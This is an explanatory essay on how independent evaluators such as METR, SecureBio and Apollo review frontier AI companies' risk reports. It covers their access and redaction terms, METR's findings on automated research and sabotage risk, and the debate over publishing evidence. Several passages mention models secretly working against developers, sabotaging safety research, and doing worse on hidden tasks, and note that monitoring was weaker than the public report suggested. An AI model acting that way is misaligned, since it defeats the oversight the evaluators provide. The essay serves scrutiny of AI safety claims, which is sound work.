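A company that won't publish its evidence can show it to an independent evaluator, who then reports on it publicly. The STREAM standard allows this for individual details, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went much further by letting evaluators work inside the company. Readers still don't see the data, so how far they can trust the report depends largely on the evaluator's competence and the terms it works under.

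### A statement in place of a detail

Under STREAM, a developer that considers a detail too hazardous to publish can use third-party attestation. The developer leaves the detail out of the model report, gives it to an independent body, and publishes that body's statement that it has seen the detail.

Suppose a company doesn't publish the rubric for a weapon-planning trial. A government institute could state that it received the rubric on May 3, before grading began. Readers would then know that the company hadn't written the rubric to suit the results, but not whether it was any good. The statement would be much more useful if the institute had also regraded some of the plans and reported how often it agreed with the company's graders.

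### Anthropic's terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started work under these terms. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's description of the accord doesn't mention a level of access or a right to publish, so the contract with each evaluator matters more than the accord.

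Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) lists the main exclusions as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic considers the architecture risky to leak and usually irrelevant to safety, but will share it with special approval. The six work under an enforceable contract, and METR has to keep their work separate from the rest of its staff.

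METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them. METR may tell the public how much access it really had.

Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower terms. In July, SecureBio published a pilot review of the chemical and biological part of the February risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review. SecureBio agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe with known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from new weapons was low but quite uncertain. SecureBio has since started reviewing the August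 report, and Anthropic will consider giving it wider access afterwards.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too big to depend on one client, but Anthropic will pay it directly to evaluate Anthropic. Anthropic would prefer funding from governments or a pooled fund, but neither kind of funding exists yet for this purpose.

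### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's commitment by pledging to do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs.

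Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

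| | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Similar to the company's own risk staff, with a few exclusions | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in set categories. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, pilot review | Unredacted report, extra documents, written questions | Anthropic could block or redact. |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some staff | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |

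Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Both companies have so far given outside evaluators the widest access for work on alignment, monitoring and the automation of AI research. The biological trials with the most sensitive transcripts and rubrics have had less of this scrutiny. SecureBio, the specialist in that area, has been working under Anthropic's older, more restrictive terms.

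### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company. For the first, in October 2025, it received both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR staff acknowledged that they had to assume Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith, and that their methods wouldn't be reliable if a company tried to game the review. In a later review, of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Members of the public can't assess the redactions this way because they can't see the redacted text.

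Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented, so its agreement isn't enough to show that the report supported the conclusion. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

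METR criticised the survey's small sample as well, which can be a much bigger problem than one miscounted answer. If $n$ randomly chosen people answer a question and all of them answer no, the share of all staff who would answer yes could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For ten people the limit is 26%, and for nine it is 28%. Miscounting the tenth person barely changes it, but either way a unanimous "no" is weak evidence that nobody at the company would say yes. An outsider with the individual answers can spot the miscount, while anyone who knows the sample size can calculate the limit.

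In October METR reviewed a section of the August risk report on misaligned models. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. The unredacted report described past cases of worrying behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading these accounts, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker and that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

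Anthropic had the right to block or redact this review and did neither. According to METR, its discussions with Anthropic before publication led to small changes in wording and a better method for one experiment, but didn't change any conclusions. That is encouraging, although an evaluator may soften its draft to avoid a veto. METR's harsh findings make this less likely here.

### A redacted assessment of AI research

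METR published two documents on November 5 about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions of the speed-up. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading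 indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions fit 1.97, so nobody could have made this criticism without seeing the private figures.

The other document described METR's own investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that on well-specified tasks the company's models were probably improving around twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

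METR based this partly on a benchmark index, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

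METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors develop AI faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms give it.

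Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could make things worse if faster AI development is dangerous. The redactions also came with a table showing which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. A reader who thought AI accounted for only 40% of the acceleration would have little evidence to argue from.

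### Access, judgement and evidence

In September 2026, soon after the companies had made their commitments, the Washington think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The title states the main objection. An evaluator can have full access to a company and still give the public only an opinion.

The same month, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in detail for publishing the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to behave like scientists, by producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers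 would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgment on every hard question.

Cotra expects publishing detailed findings to help in several ways. Companies learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents, since sharing it privately with a competitor is awkward and legally difficult. They need enough detail to try a method on their own models and to work out common standards. Scientists outside the industry could also contribute, and they would probably weigh safety against speed differently because they gain less from going fast. Publication would also expose weak evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether it investigated properly, and a company could choose a friendly one.

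Cotra writes mainly about loss of control, but the argument applies equally to biological tests. If three evaluators each report privately that a company's uplift trial was "adequate", nobody outside learns how many participants an adequate trial needs. Publishing the sample size and interval would let other developers copy the design or explain why they think the sample is too small.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. She considers METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face a fairly good example. It had an appendix on methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code. The redacted assessment of Anthropic's research, which appeared six weeks after her essay, fell much further short of her ideal.

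Other objections are practical. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators need the right expertise, that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Embedded evaluators also give attackers another target. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

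Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, because it relies on donations and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it does need the free computing Anthropic supplies and permission to enter the building. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. However, a bank can't remove its examiners after a critical report, while a company that invites evaluators can lose interest or decline to renew their contract. Outside pressure can also interrupt access, as it apparently did for Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

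### Rules for evaluators and responses from companies

Evaluators can bind themselves to rules that make pressure easier to spot. SecureBio follows a standard it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and adds rules of its own. It discloses whether a developer paid for an assessment, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. It also states which versions of the model it could test. Developers see the report before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they may not redact results to hide poor performance. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

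Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't quote a favourable finding out of context. It publishes errata if it finds mistakes or changes its mind. These rules address much of Cotra's worry about weak evaluators, because readers can judge SecureBio over time from its public record of reports and corrections. The rules don't guarantee independence in every project, since SecureBio accepted Anthropic's right to block its pilot review of the risk report.

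SecureBio has a rule of giving only overall summary statistics, which makes its results harder to recompute. The rule is meant to stop developers from picking out particular tasks and improving their models on them. That concern is reasonable even if each question's grade is listed under an arbitrary number, because a developer that runs the model may have a log of the questions and could try to match them to the grades. SecureBio could reduce the risk by depositing the grades only after it retires a set of questions. In the meantime, it keeps some tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do suspiciously worse on them than on the rest.

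An evaluator's report may also have little effect on the company. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, covers 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. The paper also found effects on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one of the 40 involved binding action.

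A response counts only if the company documents a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and credits the finding that led to it, so the 86% may include findings that companies acted on without saying so. Companies often fix security problems quietly, and some may not want to admit that an outsider found them. But even if they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, 77 significant findings (43%) would still lack an adequate response. A contract for embedded evaluation could require the company to answer each finding in writing by a set date and let the evaluator publish a list of those still open.

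### What attestation can replace

Attestation works well for facts that one competent outsider can check on behalf of most readers. An evaluator can confirm that a company wrote its danger threshold before the test, that graders didn't know who had used the model, or that a redacted passage contains a pathogen's name. An evaluator inside the company may also be able to count the tests the company ran and dropped, including those on models it never released, which published data would not reveal.

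It works less well when people disagree about how to interpret the evidence. In Active Site's laboratory trial, an attestor asked to check the coding could have confirmed, correctly, that 56 people had requested the right DNA under the trial's definition. Rodriguez and colleagues found the problem because they questioned the definition and went back to the notebooks. An attestor might have done the same, but a single reader can easily miss something. If each reader has a chance $q$ of noticing a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent readers notices it is

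$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 20%, one reader will probably miss the mistake, while at least one of ten will catch it 89% of the time. Ten readers with the same training and assumptions would catch it less often, so it helps if some of them disagree with the company or with the first evaluator.

Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. More people could then examine evidence that is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to release, which would be especially useful if someone other than Anthropic chose some of the evaluators. But Anthropic could publish a table of anonymous grades for anyone to read.
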